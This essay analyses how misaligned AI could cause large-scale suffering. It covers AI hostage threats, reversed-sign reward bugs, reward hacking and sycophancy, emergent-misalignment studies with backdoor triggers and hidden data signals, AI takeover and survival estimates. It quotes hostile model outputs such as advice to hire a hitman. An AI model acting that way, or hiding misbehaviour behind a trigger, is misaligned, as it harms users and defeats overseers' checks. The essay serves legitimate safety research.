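The target's doubts reduce the AI's leverage, but the AI may be able to compensate by adding captives. If the target thinks there is a 10% chance that simulated people can suffer, and weights harms by their probability, it will care as much about ten simulated captives as about one who certainly suffers. At 20 watts per simulated brain, the nine extra captives would use only 180 watts. But a target that reasoned this way could lose everything to an AI that was bluffing, so it would have a strong reason to ignore claims it couldn't verify.

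An indifferent AI would often prefer to bluff. It gains when the target believes the suffering is real, and a convincing, painless imitation could achieve that with fewer resources. If the target had a reliable test for suffering, the imitation would fail and the AI would need real victims to make its threats believable. A humane agent might still want the test, because a buyer such as Matolcsi would need it to check that the copies he was paying for were conscious and well.

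## Goals that refer to human minds

An AI whose final goal is about people might hurt them even when there is nobody else to influence. An AI that holds hostages, by contrast, hurts them to make someone else give in, so it has no reason to hurt them if nobody is there to do so. The waste argument depends on the assumption that the AI's final goal doesn't mention suffering. If the goal requires people to be in a bad condition, keeping them in that condition is the best use of the AI's resources. Developers want their AI to care about people, which makes a goal about people likelier than a count of possible goals suggests.

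A near miss is an alignment failure in which an AI cares about human minds but is seriously wrong in what it wants for them. Unlike a near miss between two aeroplanes, this failure does cause harm. The AI might pursue the opposite of the intended goal, follow a poor measure of what people want, seek to punish them, or value something that involves suffering.

### Reversed signs

Suppose developers write a function *V* that scores every possible future, with higher scores for futures that are better for people, and they design an AI to choose the plan with the highest expected *V*. If a mistake flips the function's sign, the AI instead chooses the plan with the lowest expected *V*, using everything it knows about what people value. The more precisely the developers had described human values, the worse the result would be. In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls this case SignFlip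 and says he hopes it is unrealistic.

His everyday example is an email from the 2016 American election. Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman received a message supposedly from Google, and an aide asked the campaign's computer staff about it. One of them meant to reply that it was illegitimate but typed "legitimate". Hackers then got into the chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

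The harm from a reversed goal depends on how low *V* can go. If *V* counts happiness minus suffering, a thriving civilisation might score 100, an empty universe 0 and a universe of torment −100, so an AI with the reversed goal would aim for torment. If *V* counts only happiness, the empty universe and the universe of torment both score 0, and the AI has no reason to torment anyone. Tomasik remarks that this may be the only good argument for the view that happiness matters and suffering doesn't.

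Developers could guard against a reversed sign by making the AI's scoring function penalize something harmless even more than torment. Suppose each unit of resources spent on torment lowers the score by 1, and each unit spent on making small grey cubes lowers it by 1,000. An AI with the correct sign would make no cubes, but if the sign were reversed, it would spend all its resources on cubes rather than torment. The cubes work like a surrogate goal, diverting harm that would otherwise fall on people. They give no protection if the mistake reverses only the part of the scoring function that concerns people.

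Armstrong has suggested another design, in which the AI's score is *X* × *U*. *U* measures how good the world is, from 0 to 1, and *X* is a switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1. An AI seeking the highest score sets the switch to 1 and an AI seeking the lowest sets it to −1, but either way it makes the world as good as possible. Both designs require a goal written as a formula, which today's leading systems don't have.

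### The 2019 bug

OpenAI once accidentally reversed a sign while training GPT-2, an early language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes training it to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Paid labellers chose the happiest of four possible continuations. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its prediction served as the reward, *r*. The researchers subtracted a penalty from *r* for drifting from the ordinary English GPT-2 had already learned, because without the penalty the model wrote things like "easily easily easily!"

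If β is the weight on the penalty, the ideal model writes each continuation with a probability proportional to *ρe*^(*r*/β), where *ρ* is the probability that the original model would have written it and *r* is its reward. Suppose β is 1 and two continuations start out equally likely, the first with a reward of 2 and the second with −2. After training, the model would write the first about 55 times as often as the second.

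While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural English. In effect, the probability became proportional to *ρe*^(−*r*/β), which makes the worse continuation in the example 55 times as likely as the better one. The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

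The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labellers needed a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory stop the production line.

The bug shows that a reversed sign can leave a system's competence intact. But the text was "maximally bad" only by a rule about tone and explicit content, and it hurt nobody.

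*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the incident, contains the main objection to treating it as a warning. For a reversed sign to produce torment, nearly everything else about the AI has to be right. If its description of human value is wrong, reversing it probably wouldn't produce torment, and the AI would instead use people as fuel and building material. The AI also has to learn well enough to pursue the reversed goal effectively. Many other sign errors are harmless, such as reversing a bonus for trying new strategies, which would just make a system avoid them.

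Another commenter expected people to notice and switch the system off, as OpenAI did. The commenter argued that an AI that learned the wrong goal from the start would behave badly while still too weak to deceive anyone. Others replied that the developers might be negligent or in a race, or that the AI might improve too fast for them to react. The commenter accepted one exception, in which developers insert a goal into an AI that already knows a lot about the world, but seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

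Developers today do something in between, using rewards to shape a model that has already learned a great deal from text. GPT-2 still wrote fluent English when the sign of its reward was reversed because it had learned English beforehand. However, rewards change a model's behaviour gradually, and developers can inspect its output many times during training. A reversed sign could therefore go unnoticed only if the model hid its new behaviour or nobody checked the output.

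### Approval and measured satisfaction

Developers usually can't measure what they want, so they reward a proxy that is easier to measure and normally goes along with it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that learned to score on average 20% higher than human players in a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race.

Human approval is a proxy too. In the 2019 experiments, labellers also compared summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues thought the human summaries were better. They suspect that labellers worked quickly by checking for copied text, which is usually accurate, and choosing it.

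A larger failure of the same kind reached the public in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to lecture slides by the AI researcher Lambert, OpenAI had used a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards during training. The new version did well on benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers said it "felt off", but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

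These failures were mild because the systems had little power over the people judging them. Suppose a superintelligence asks people each day how satisfied they are, from 0 to 10, and its goal is to maximise the average answer. If 80 of 100 people answer 8 and 20 answer 2, the average is 6.8. The AI could improve the lives of the 20. It could also kill them, which would raise the average to 8, or punish anyone who answered less than 10, which would raise it to 10. The pain would then be a means, as it was for the overseer with a whip. A drug or a change to people's brains might get the same answers painlessly, and the AI would use whichever method took the fewest resources.

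An AI with a goal like this might replace people, as in Yudkowsky's example of the tiny smiley faces. Developers who foresaw this could define the goal to count only answers from living humans. The AI would have to keep people alive, but it would still have no reason to care how they felt, only what they said. A definition that is harder to satisfy with fakes can therefore make a bad outcome worse, unless it also accounts for people's real condition.

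The number of victims depends on whether the AI maximises an average or a total. An AI that maximises an average has no reason to create more people, but one that maximises the total number of satisfied answers has a reason to create as many as it can. Using the Sun's entire output, at 100 watts per person, it could keep about 4 × 10^24 people answering, which would be an s-risk if their lives were bad.

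An AI could also aim to create happiness but misunderstand what it is. In Tomasik's second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It builds creatures with slightly abnormal brains, who live with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to make anyone miserable. DiGiovanni describes a worse version, in which the AI mistakes a form of suffering for happiness and deliberately creates as many minds as possible in that state.

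### Learned spite and retribution

Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them. Many Christians and Muslims have long held that eternal torment is just. Tomasik worries that human values could worsen if such beliefs became more popular among the world's elites. He also admits to occasionally enjoying other people's misfortunes. Even an AI trained without error could acquire the goal of punishing people if it learned values like these.

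Retribution would probably have a limited number of victims, since the AI would punish only those it blamed. These might include people who had tried to shut it down or had mistreated other AIs. If it punished 1,000 people for a million years each, the total would be a billion person-years of punishment. That is slightly less than the person-years of hunger in a two-month global famine, though each victim would suffer far more than a person in the famine. The total could grow much larger if the AI punished copies of its victims or blamed everyone who had failed to help.

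Training might also produce spite without any human example. DiGiovanni cites work in game theory on how selection can favour agents that prefer to harm others. Suppose developers train two AIs against each other and keep whichever finishes ahead. An AI that gives up 1 point to lower its rival's score by 3 gains 2 points on the rival, so it is more likely to be kept. If developers instead compare each AI with the average of 99 rivals, lowering one rival's score by 3 reduces that average by only about 0.03, far less than the 1 point the AI gives up. Contests between a few agents are therefore the most likely to select for spite.

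A desire for revenge can also make threats believable, because an agent that enjoys retaliating loses little by carrying them out. Its targets then have more reason to comply. An AI that had learned retaliation only as a tactic would give it up when it stopped working, but one that had come to want revenge for its own sake would keep retaliating even after it had defeated every rival.

DiGiovanni also thinks an AI might imitate vengeful behaviour in human data. His example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which wrote vengefully to some users in early 2023. Researchers have since found a way to make AIs produce hostile statements in the laboratory.

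### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) on one narrow bad habit could make it hostile in unrelated conversations. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, gives the fullest account.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or explanation. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o judge how harmful the answers were. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The newer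 GPT-4.1, when fine-tuned, gave them about 50% of the time.

Some of the answers were openly hostile. One said that AIs should enslave humans. Another advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. A third suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make them woozy.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention the code implies matters more than the code itself. They also hid the effect by training a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. The model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would have missed the misalignment.

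Other kinds of bad training examples can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every dataset made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect. But models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned.

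Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that misalignment could even spread through lists of numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate number sequences and removed any sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A developer could read every line of such data without finding anything wrong.

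### The villain the model already knows

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning. Then they strengthened each one to see how the model's answers changed.

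Ten features strongly affected misalignment, and the "toxic persona" feature had the largest effect. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned such a character in their written reasoning, for example a "bad boy persona".

Rewards give a model very little information, since each answer gets only a single number. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This suggests that a goal about people could have a short description in a system that has learned from human writing. To produce a cruel character, training would only have to select one the model has already learned to represent.

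In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where these characters come from. They fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal and security advice and got misaligned answers in 17% to 35% of cases. In one model, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62%, and the model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found, among other things, villains from fiction, stories of domination and accounts of abuse.

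Training on those documents did not reproduce the effect. With lightly edited versions, the misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and the model that reached that rate also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model rewrote the same material as questions and answers, training on them produced misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, with few incoherent ones. Vetter and colleagues don't yet know whether the higher rate comes from the question-and-answer format or from something about model-written text. They also don't know whether the documents they found were in the four models' own training data.

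### Hostile text as evidence about goals

Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour they found as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". A model that recommends a hitman to one user and expired pills to another isn't following a plan, and no experiment showed it giving up anything so that people would be hurt.

The behaviour is also inconsistent, and even GPT-4.1 answered acceptably about half the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varied widely between questions and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict its later scores. This suggests that each question brings out whatever the model already associates with it. Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, whereas an AI with a settled final goal would try to protect that goal from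 change.

The tests are narrow. The main one has eight questions, and critics have called it unrealistic and sensitive to how researchers set the thresholds. Betley and colleagues accept that their evaluations may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

Most of the features that Vetter and colleagues found effective concerned power and control, and few involved a wish for anyone to suffer. A superintelligence that wanted to rule the world might treat people terribly, but the waste argument would still apply to any suffering that didn't help it rule.

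Hostile text is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would want people to suffer, and better evidence that developers can't foresee which character a small amount of training will bring out. A more informative experiment would let an AI agent hurt someone only by accepting a lower score on its task. If the agent repeatedly did so, even with no audience and nothing to gain later, hurting people would begin to look like one of its final goals.

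### Values that bring suffering with them

An AI could want something many people consider good and still cause enormous suffering. DiGiovanni gives the example of agents that value undisturbed nature for its own sake, as many people do now. Simulated forests would not satisfy them, so they might spread living things to other planets. Each planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history, with its predators, parasites and famines. An AI that did this on a million planets would cause an s-risk.

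If an AI's goal were to keep nature undisturbed, the suffering of wild animals would be a side effect, but the AI could not relieve it without acting against that goal, since even vaccinating one deer would disturb nature.

Developers want an AI to follow instructions, so they might also create one that values obedience. If it came to value obedience in everyone, it would want people to do as they were told. If it cared only about how often people obeyed, simple, harmless orders would be enough. But if it valued obedience more when obeying was hard, it would have a reason to give orders that were painful to follow.

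Some good deeds require a victim. Tomasik describes the Buddhist custom of freeing captive animals, which has become a business in some places. Organisations order birds in bulk to release, and hunters wait nearby to recapture them. Similarly, an AI that valued rescues for their own sake would need a supply of people in danger.

### The near-miss curve

All these failures require an AI whose goal concerns people or other sentient beings, which is the kind of AI that alignment research tries to build. Tomasik therefore expects the risk of a near miss to rise to a peak as alignment research improves, and then fall. With no such research, he expects something like a paperclip maximiser and almost no risk of a near miss, and with perfect research there is no near miss either. He compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no money at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most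 at some rate in between.

A simple model produces this shape. In it, an AI's goal has ten parts that developers must get right, and whether they get one part right is independent of the others. A near miss is a goal with exactly one wrong part.

| Chance of getting each part right | All ten right | Exactly one wrong | Two or more wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 12.1% | 85.1% |
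| 90% | 34.9% | 38.7% | 26.4% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% |

As developers improve from 70% to 90% on each part, near misses become about three times as likely. Beyond 90%, progress makes both near misses and larger failures rarer.

The curve shows only the risk of near misses. Larger failures can also cause suffering, through experiments, threats or suffering workers, but they become less likely as alignment improves. Between 70% and 90%, the chance of a near miss rises by 26.6 percentage points while the chance of a larger failure falls by 58.7. Assuming a fully aligned AI would cause no suffering, total expected suffering would rise over this range only if the average near miss caused more than about 2.2 times as much as the average larger failure.

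Tomasik says it isn't obvious that near misses are worse on average. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough about human values to avoid creating anyone in extreme agony, whereas nothing in a paperclip maximiser's goal would stop it from simulating people in unbearable pain if the results were useful. But he thinks cases like SignFlip could be so terrible that they dominate the average even if very unlikely.

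Tomasik illustrates this with a rough calculation, which supposes that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI a concern for suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while an AI with the sign of that concern reversed would produce the maximum. On these figures, the concern does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a reversed sign is greater than one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and draws no firm conclusion from it. He suspects that concern about suffering is valuable among people who study these risks, but is less sure that developers should write it explicitly into an AI. He would rather see research on avoiding near misses than a general push for more or less alignment work.

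DiGiovanni likewise doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. Besides near misses, he worries that an obedient AI could give a cruel owner enormous power, and that an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without preventing its suffering.

Nobody knows which side of the peak developers are on. The curve may also start too low for today's systems. A language model represents people, pain and revenge before anyone tries to align it, so its goals could involve people even with no alignment research. If so, the risk doesn't start near zero and has less room to rise.

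Dislike of suffering may also be one of the easiest human values to learn. It appears in nearly every culture and throughout human writing, so an AI with even a rough idea of what people want would probably have learned it. Suppose one part of the ten-part model is the AI's attitude to suffering. If developers have a 90% chance of getting each part right, there is a 3.9% chance that they get only the attitude to suffering wrong. If their chance of getting that part right is 99.9%, and the others stay at 90%, the figure falls to 0.04%.

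This objection works best against the scenario in which an AI misunderstands what people want. It is less persuasive about retribution, because people who hate suffering in general often approve of it for their enemies. It doesn't apply to an AI whose goal has its sign reversed, since learning exactly what people find unbearable would make that AI better at producing it. An AI might also learn that burns hurt children without learning how to tell whether a digital mind, which has no face and can't scream, is in pain.

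## Published estimates of suffering outcomes and extinction

Almost no one has published a number for how likely AI is to cause severe suffering on a large scale. The near-miss curve has no numerical scale, and the other routes, such as threats and simulations, have no curve. Sotala and Gloor's paper, DiGiovanni's guide and 80,000 Hours' short career profile *S-risks* compare suffering with extinction in words. In an online discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a rough number for one specific failure, a reversed sign in an AI's goal.

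Estimates of extinction are much more common. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the risk of extinction by 2100. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety agreed to share their estimates. Several researchers have also guessed how many people would survive a misaligned takeover. This matters here because people now alive can suffer for years only if the AI leaves them alive that long.

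| Who and when | Event | Condition | Figure or wording | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Severe suffering far beyond all in Earth's past | None | "Comparable" in probability to extinction | Description of possible routes |
| 80,000 Hours, undated | Outcomes worse than extinction | None | "Much lower" than extinction | Guess |
| DiGiovanni, 2023 | The worst s-risks | None | "Much less likely" than extinction | Judgement |
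| Kokotajlo, 2020 | Catastrophe from a reversed sign | None stated | 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten | Hunch, revised once |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | None | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Survey |
| Safety meeting, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% | Survey |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | None | Median 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | Forecasts with incentives |
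| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover in which most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | None | 11% | Personal guess |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Extinction within 300 years | Misaligned takeover | About 25% | Chain of guesses |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Share of living people who die | Misaligned takeover | About 50% | Chain of guesses |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | Someone builds superintelligence with present methods | Expected outcome | Argument |

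### Comparisons in words

Sotala and Gloor make the strongest claim about suffering. In their abstract they call s-risks "of a comparable severity and probability as risks of extinction". In the introduction they require only that a risk have "some reasonable probability" to be worth working on. They try to meet this lower standard by describing ways such suffering could come about, including suffering workers and simulated people. Plausible routes are a reason not to dismiss an outcome, but they don't show that it is about as likely as extinction.

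80,000 Hours guesses that suffering outcomes are very unlikely, and cites this as one reason it concentrates on extinction. It also says it doesn't know, since fewer than 50 people worldwide work on the subject. It suggests two reasons for optimism. People may have strong incentives to prevent such outcomes, and agents in general seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering. The second reason is weak because it concerns an agent's own suffering, not the suffering it causes others. People who avoid pain themselves still buy chicken from factory farms, and 80,000 Hours lists factory farming as a precedent for suffering outcomes.

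Much of the apparent disagreement between these two positions may come from the definition, because they concern different events. A civilisation can flourish on balance and still contain what Sotala and Gloor call an astronomical suffering outcome. Few people would call such a future worse than extinction, so 80,000 Hours' guess does not cover it. 80,000 Hours thinks the future will very likely contain some suffering, and accepts that there could be vastly more than Earth has seen.

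DiGiovanni's comparison is even narrower, covering only the worst s-risks. It deserves a little extra weight because he wrote it in a guide that argues for working on s-risks, where a high estimate would have helped his case. But he offers it in half a sentence, as an impression, and doesn't derive it from anything.

"Much less likely" is also too vague to calculate with. If extinction has a 5% chance, the phrase could accurately describe a chance of 0.5% or one in ten million, which differ by a factor of 50,000.

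### Where the 1 in 30,000 comes from

People who quote Kokotajlo's figure usually give it as 1 in 30,000, plus or minus an order of magnitude (1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000). It comes from *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, the discussion of OpenAI's reversed-sign bug. Another participant argued that developers would notice such a bug and switch the system off, and Kokotajlo replied that this had lowered his estimate by about a factor of ten. When the participant asked what his estimate had been before, he said he hadn't had a specific number in mind but would probably have said something like 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. Dividing that by ten gives 1 in 30,000.

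The estimate is a hunch that he reconstructed from memory and adjusted for one argument. He did not go much lower because the bug had already happened once, at a major AI company. He expected developers to pay more attention in future, but thought this would reduce the chance by only another factor of ten or so. That is a sensible way to reason from a single case, but one bug in an early language model is very weak evidence of how often a reversed sign would survive testing in a far more powerful system.

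The other participant gave odds of less than one in a million, but for extinction rather than torment. The scenario was that a system that starts out knowing nothing and learns from a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed a problem. The participant stopped at one in a million because they distrusted smaller probabilities in general, and would have given similar odds to a mugger who claimed to be God. Kokotajlo thought that even one chance in a million would be too high for something so bad.

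Both figures cover only part of the total suffering risk, because a reversed sign is only one kind of near miss and near misses are only one route to suffering. If Kokotajlo's figure were correct, the chance of severe suffering from all causes would be at least 1 in 30,000 and might be far higher.

In 2025 Kokotajlo put the chance of doom from AI at 70–80%, more than 20,000 times his figure for a reversed sign. This ratio doesn't measure how much likelier he thinks extinction is than suffering, because the two guesses are about five years apart, "doom" can include outcomes other than extinction, and he gave no figure for threats, experiments or suffering workers.

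### Surveys that combine extinction with other outcomes

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human "extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of those who answered gave 5% or more. The mean was much higher than the median because some gave very high figures.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out the second half of the question, which covered outcomes other than extinction. Three researchers could each correctly answer 5% while expecting different things if AI goes wrong. One might expect everyone to die, another might expect an AI to run the world and keep people comfortable but powerless, and the third might expect it to keep people in torment. The survey results would not distinguish between them.

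Another question in the survey used a scale of outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median estimate for the extremely bad category was also about 5%. A researcher who feared something worse than extinction would have had to put it in the same category.

The survey's respondents may also not represent the field. About 14% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part (2,778 of roughly 20,000). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the results overstate how worried the field is.

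The people at the February 2026 meeting were even less typical, since most had chosen to work on these risks, and the published results cover only those who agreed to share their answers. Their median of 25% is better evidence of what AI safety specialists believe than of what AI researchers in general believe. The question again combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. A broader survey question, from 2021, asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what people intended. That could include extinction, torment or a merely disappointing future.

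Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters put this at 2.13% and AI experts at 12%, between four and six times their figures for extinction. Both groups therefore thought that humanity would probably survive such a disaster. But the survivors might simply rebuild, and the forecasts don't cover whether an AI would still be in control or how people would live.

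Nobody will be able to check forecasts about 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded forecasters on long-range questions for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages forecasters to be careful, but also to agree with each other. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT, and some participants may think very differently now.

No large survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked about outcomes worse than extinction as a separate event. A survey could ask respondents to assume a misaligned takeover and divide 100% probability among everyone dying within a year, people surviving in tolerable conditions, and people surviving in conditions worse than death. It would also need a question about minds the AI created later, since they could suffer in any of the three cases.

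### Who would survive a takeover

In spring 2023 Paul Christiano said on a podcast that there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level. Fortune (2023) reported this alongside his estimate of a 10–20% chance of a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. People misread the figures, so he published a breakdown, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. This is the sum of 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for failures such as creating a permanent dystopia.

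Christiano thought most humans would die in half of the takeover cases, or 11% overall. Adding the 9% for other causes gives a 20% chance that most people die. That leaves 26% for futures that go irreversibly wrong while most people are still alive after ten years. Any lasting suffering among people now alive would mostly have to occur in these futures. He doesn't say how bad they would be, and a permanent dystopia could range from a comfortable life under censorship to torture.

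He says readers should treat his estimates as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. Only his estimate of a 15% chance that AI built by humans takes over relates closely to his work, and he doesn't recommend relying even on that.

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt breaks the question into more steps. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from deals with other agents. He sees a 20% chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough, perhaps because the AI was impatient or racing other AIs. This gives a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI would have a slight reason and that it would be enough.

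After allowing for AIs with stronger reasons and AIs in no hurry to expand, he estimates a 15% chance that the AI's industry kills everyone. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent, and 5% for killing in the course of taking over, for a total of roughly 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die anyway, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

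The 68% result depends heavily on Greenblatt's first guess, an 85% chance that an AI would care even slightly. A reader commenting on the notes put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% lowers the result to 12% and makes extinction the likely outcome. Neither Greenblatt nor the commenter has data on how a superintelligence would treat people, and Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative.

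Christiano and Greenblatt both estimate that about half of humanity would die in a takeover. Their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be, because both took part in the same debate over Soares's essay and both rely mainly on the idea that a tiny amount of care would be enough for an AI to spare people. Christiano's figure covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, so his full estimate could be somewhat higher.

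Yudkowsky and Soares put survival far lower. Yudkowsky's published estimate of doom is above 95%, and the prediction in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional on someone building superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem*, from the research institute where both work, predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if people develop smarter-than-human AI this decade. One defender of the book has written that their pessimism comes from years of failing to find solutions, and that readers would be mistaken to become equally pessimistic from the book alone. Those years of failure are some evidence that alignment is hard, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI that escaped control would keep anyone alive.

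### Survival and suffering

People who survive a takeover could have almost any quality of life. One person who replied to Christiano with different guesses thought many people would live reasonable lives in about half of takeovers. The probability of survival puts an upper limit on the probability of long-term suffering among living people, but it doesn't show how likely that suffering is.

Nobody has published an estimate of *q*, the chance that any survivors of a takeover would suffer severely for a long time. On Greenblatt's figures, some people survive in 75% of takeovers, so the chance of such suffering after a takeover is 0.75*q*. This is 0.75% if *q* is 1%, and 37.5% if *q* is 50%. At the higher value, severe suffering would be more likely than extinction, which has a 25% chance.

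A higher survival rate also does not necessarily mean proportionally more suffering. An AI that spared people because it cared about them slightly might also use a few resources to keep them comfortable, which would raise the survival rate and lower *q*. An AI that kept people as hostages would raise both. The survival estimates combine these cases, although Greenblatt considers care and trade much more likely than any wish to harm people.

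His definition of death also covers some people who could be in agony. He counts people as dead if the AI uploads them to a computer against their will, or alters them without consent in a way they would consider as bad as death or worse. He mentions separately that other outcomes for living people could be as bad as death or worse, but gives no figure for them.

His definition of extinction doesn't count humans the AI creates later as survivors if they don't descend in any real sense from people now alive. If an AI killed everyone and then ran a trillion suffering simulations of invented people, he would classify the outcome as extinction, though by most definitions it could also be an s-risk. His 25% estimate therefore includes some futures with enormous suffering.

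### Why the figures can't be averaged

The average of Kokotajlo's 1 in 30,000 and AI Impacts' 5% is about 2.5%, but that number isn't meaningful because the two estimates are for different outcomes. Kokotajlo's covers a single kind of software error with hellish results, while AI Impacts' covers nearly every way in which people could permanently lose control of their future.

The estimates also differ in their conditions. Greenblatt's 25% applies only if a takeover has happened. Multiplying it by Christiano's 22% chance of a takeover gives 5.5%, which covers less than the survey's median of 5% because the survey also counted permanent disempowerment. A misaligned takeover would disempower humanity whether or not anyone died, so the comparable figure from Christiano is at least 22%. The multiplication also assumes that both men define a takeover the same way, but Greenblatt excludes cases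 in which an AI gains power through deals with people that it mostly honours.

None of the non-numerical comparisons is specific to misaligned takeovers. 80,000 Hours mentions a permanent human dictatorship as one outcome that could be worse than extinction. Some people in the field doubt that suffering risks are higher after a misaligned takeover than without one, because a cruel person might control an obedient AI. So a claim that extinction is much more likely than severe suffering overall may not hold in the cases where an AI takes over.

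The estimates also cover different victims and periods. Christiano looks ten years ahead, the tournament's forecasts stop at 2100 and Greenblatt allows 300 years, and all three count people now alive or their descendants. Sotala and Gloor include every mind that will ever exist. An AI might start running simulations that contain suffering in the year 3000, after all three forecast periods have ended. Two people could therefore agree about every survey and forecast in the table even if one thinks s-risks are as likely as extinction and the other thinks they are a thousand times less likely.

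## Comparing suffering with extinction by probability and severity

Since nobody has published the chance of severe, lasting suffering after a misaligned takeover, anyone who wants a figure has to build one from parts. The AI has to keep or make beings that can feel, it has to treat them in a way that makes them suffer severely, and the treatment has to last. Each use that a superintelligence might have for sentient beings is a separate route to that outcome. On route 1, let *k*₁ be the chance that the AI keeps or makes the beings, *s*₁ the chance of severe treatment if it does, and *d*₁ the chance that severe treatment lasts. The chance *P* of a suffering outcome by any route is then

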